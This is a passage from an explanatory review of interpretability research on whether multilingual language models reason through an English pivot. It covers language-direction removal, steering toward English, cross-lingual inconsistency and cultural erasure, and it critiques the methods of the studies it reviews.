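| MGSM, English | 6.8% | 57.0% | 18.4% | 0.4% |

With English instructions, Qwen mostly stopped answering in the language of the question, but its accuracy on MMLU rose. Replying in English to English instructions is arguably reasonable, so the first and third rows are better evidence of a failure.

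A model can evidently switch languages more often with English instructions even if it has no English pivot. BLOOM and Qwen both switched much more often with English instructions, but the same study found an English lean only in Qwen's middle layers, using the logit lens. That lean may therefore not explain Qwen's switching.

The researchers then trained only the last layers, which contain 3–5% of the parameters and seem to control the output language. After this, both models used the right language more than 98% of the time in six languages, without losing accuracy. Training the whole model worked about equally well, but training only the last layers left the earlier ones unchanged, so any bias toward English there should remain. An English pivot may make it easier for a model to slip into English, but it doesn't force the model to answer in English.

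### Removing the language from the hidden states

If language and reasoning are separate parts of a hidden state, removing the language part should leave the reasoning intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this in ten models. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for each of 11 languages and found the directions in which these averages differ. They then removed those directions from the state h while the model worked on a problem:

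h′ = h − λ · U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are the language directions, and λ sets how much to remove. If the only language direction is the second dimension, the state (3, 4) becomes (3, 0) with λ = 1 and (3, 2) with λ = 0.5. A negative λ strengthens the language part, so λ = −0.5 gives (3, 6).

The researchers removed the language part in the middle layers and put it back in the higher ones so that the model could still answer in the right language. Average accuracy rose in every model, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points on MGSM, 0.5 to 4.0 on a multilingual MMLU, and 1.0 to 5.9 on XWinograd, a test of common sense. Some of the large relative gains are small in absolute terms. In one model, accuracy in Swahili doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%, or from 8 problems solved to 16.

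Zhao and colleagues also compared the method with further training of Qwen-2.5-3B. Removing the language part raised the model's average MGSM accuracy from 55.8% to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% from reinforcement learning. Training on translated solutions lowered accuracy to 49.1%, possibly because machine translation introduced errors.

The intervention caused these gains, but it's less clear why. In the model where Swahili accuracy doubled, English accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 84.8%, which was more than the model's average gain. The intervention shouldn't have helped with English problems if it worked by making other languages more like English. Removing the same number of random directions would show whether the improvement has anything to do with language, but the main experiments don't include this control. The intervention also probably leaves some language information in place, since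 Punglia and colleagues found that a new classifier could still identify the language after a similar edit.

The changes in the hidden states are more informative about English. After the removal, the states for other languages moved towards the English states, which barely moved. The method guarantees some convergence because it removes the differences between the languages' averages, but it doesn't guarantee convergence near English. Even the Chinese states converged near English in Qwen-2.5-7B, although its developer trained it mainly on Chinese and English. When the researchers removed more of the language part without restoring it, the models increasingly answered in English.

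This is causal evidence that English is the default *output* language and that other languages need an extra signal, much as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It doesn't show that an English pivot makes the models reason better, because a neutral concept space with English as its default output would give the same results.

Removing the language part more strongly also improved accuracy, and adding to it reduced accuracy, most steeply in QwQ-32B. But strong removal also switched the written reasoning to English, which could improve accuracy by itself. The gains in the main experiment are more convincing because the models mostly kept to the question's language as often as before.

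### Does it help to keep to one internal language?

A model might lose information if its middle layers switch between English and Japanese. Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested whether models that keep to one internal language answer more accurately. They used small versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and LLM-jp-3 (1 to 1.8 billion parameters) and asked questions with single-token answers about translation, geography and culture.

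To disturb the internal language, they put text about the culture and history of a country before each question, followed by an instruction to act as if in that language. This text filled between 20% and 100% of the model's maximum input. They then used the logit lens to calculate a consistency score for each language v:

score(v) = Σ KL_j · ( P_j(v) + P_{j+1}(v) ) / Σ ( P_j(v) + P_{j+1}(v) )

P_j(v) is the probability of language v at layer j, and KL_j measures how much the lens's distribution changes between layers j and j+1. Both sums include a step only if v is not the leading language after it. A model's overall score is the lowest of its languages' scores, and a lower score is supposed to mean greater consistency.

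Ozaki and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as this score rose. It did for LLM-jp on English questions with English filler text, with a correlation of −0.97. But for Gemma on the same task, accuracy rose with the score, with a correlation of +0.98. They conclude that a consistent internal language isn't always necessary for good performance.

That may be true, but the experiment provides little evidence either way. Each correlation rests on five points, and Gemma's score rounded to 0.02 at all five. Gemma and Qwen correctly answered at most 2% of the Japanese and Chinese questions about geography and culture, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The filler text also made prompts for these two models up to about 32,600 tokens long, which could reduce accuracy regardless of language.

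A more basic problem is that the score is undefined for a perfectly consistent language, which should get the best score. If English led at every layer, there would be no steps to include in the sums, and English's score would be 0/0.

### Facts that don't carry over between languages

Models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024) found this in all five models it tested. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that the inconsistency has moved to new tasks as models have improved, and that it is more common for rarer facts.

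A pivot suggests two places where a fact could get lost. The model might fail to map a Swahili question into the shared space, or it might find the answer there and fail to convert it into Swahili. But inconsistency doesn't require either. If a model answers correctly with probability p in each of two languages, independently, it will be right in exactly one of them with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is 18% when p is 90% and 50% when p is 50%. Chance matters in practice because answers also vary between runs of the same question, especially in languages with less training text.

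Lim and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy is lost when the model converts an answer into the prompt's language. In their logit-lens comparison, the English answer options usually gave more accurate and more stable predictions than the options in the prompt's language. The model may form the answer in an English-leaning representation before it can express it in the prompt's language. However, the logit lens may work better for English words because they tend to consist of fewer tokens. A higher average accuracy for English also doesn't show that the same questions were right in English in the middle layers and wrong in the final output.

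They also measured how much knowledge languages share. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of questions that a model gets right in two languages, the transfer from the first to the second is

|F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁|

Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters averaged 66% on this measure on a multilingual MMLU, where its accuracy was 48%. The figure would be about 48% if its answers in different languages were independent, so its correct answers clearly overlap to some extent across languages. Part of that overlap may come from questions that are easy in every language.

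In most of the comparisons, models were less accurate and less consistent in languages for which their middle layers leaned less towards English. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation with consistency was −0.4 for the smallest Qwen model and zero for the largest. The amount of training text in each language could explain such correlations, as it may affect both the lean towards English and the accuracy.

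Lim and colleagues therefore also steered the models towards English, using the average difference between the models' internal states for English questions and for their translations. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, this raised accuracy and made the answers match those to the English questions more often. Steering away from English lowered accuracy. In Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, steering towards English could make answers more consistent with the English ones on two of the three tests, but this lowered accuracy.

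This is the best evidence that closeness to English *causes* better answers, at least in small models. But it doesn't test the natural pivot, because the vector may also encode other differences between the questions, such as how well the model understood them.

Two other findings are consistent with an English pivot but don't show that it affects the answers. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* found that models that translate better also answer more consistently, but more multilingual training text could produce both. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports that training which improved results in Chinese, Japanese and Russian also made English words more probable in the middle layers. These were almost entirely the English words for the correct answers, but a model that is more confident in an answer may make the word for it more probable in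 every language.

### Does the pivot bring cultural bias with it?

Some questions should have different answers in different languages. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of asking for the emergency number. A model that treats all languages alike might answer "911" in every language. The paper calls the loss of such differences "cultural erasure".

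They studied alignment that researchers impose on a model, not a pivot that forms by itself. Starting with a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, they applied four methods:

- training on translated instructions and answers;
- training that makes translations similar in a middle layer;
- training that rewards answers in the language of the question;
- adding a steering vector towards English, with no training.

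A multilingual MMLU measured general knowledge, and BLEND, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, measured cultural knowledge. The country's name was removed from the BLEND questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

All four methods improved average general knowledge across six languages by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but they also reduced cultural knowledge. Rewarding answers in the question's language reduced it the most, lowering the BLEND score by 3.4 points. Part of the loss may come from the test's use of language as a substitute for country. The correct answers in Spanish were those for Spain, so a model that gave the usual Mexican answer would be marked wrong.

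The English vector is the most relevant of these to the pivot because it changes only the hidden states. It reduced cultural knowledge and improved general knowledge by just 0.3 points. This shows that moving states towards English can cause cultural errors. It doesn't show how many errors come from the model's own tendency towards English, since the unmodified model was the baseline. A more direct test would be to move the states away from English and check whether the BLEND score rises.

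There is less evidence from unaligned models. In the school-year example from Zhong and colleagues, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the American month but its later layers favoured the Japanese one, so the lean toward American culture appeared with the English pivot but did not determine the answer.

Han and colleagues found a similar division between layers in Gemma. Steering worked best in the middle layers for general knowledge and in deeper layers for cultural knowledge. When they steered each type of knowledge at the depth that suited it, both scores improved for every alignment method, though some of the cultural loss remained.
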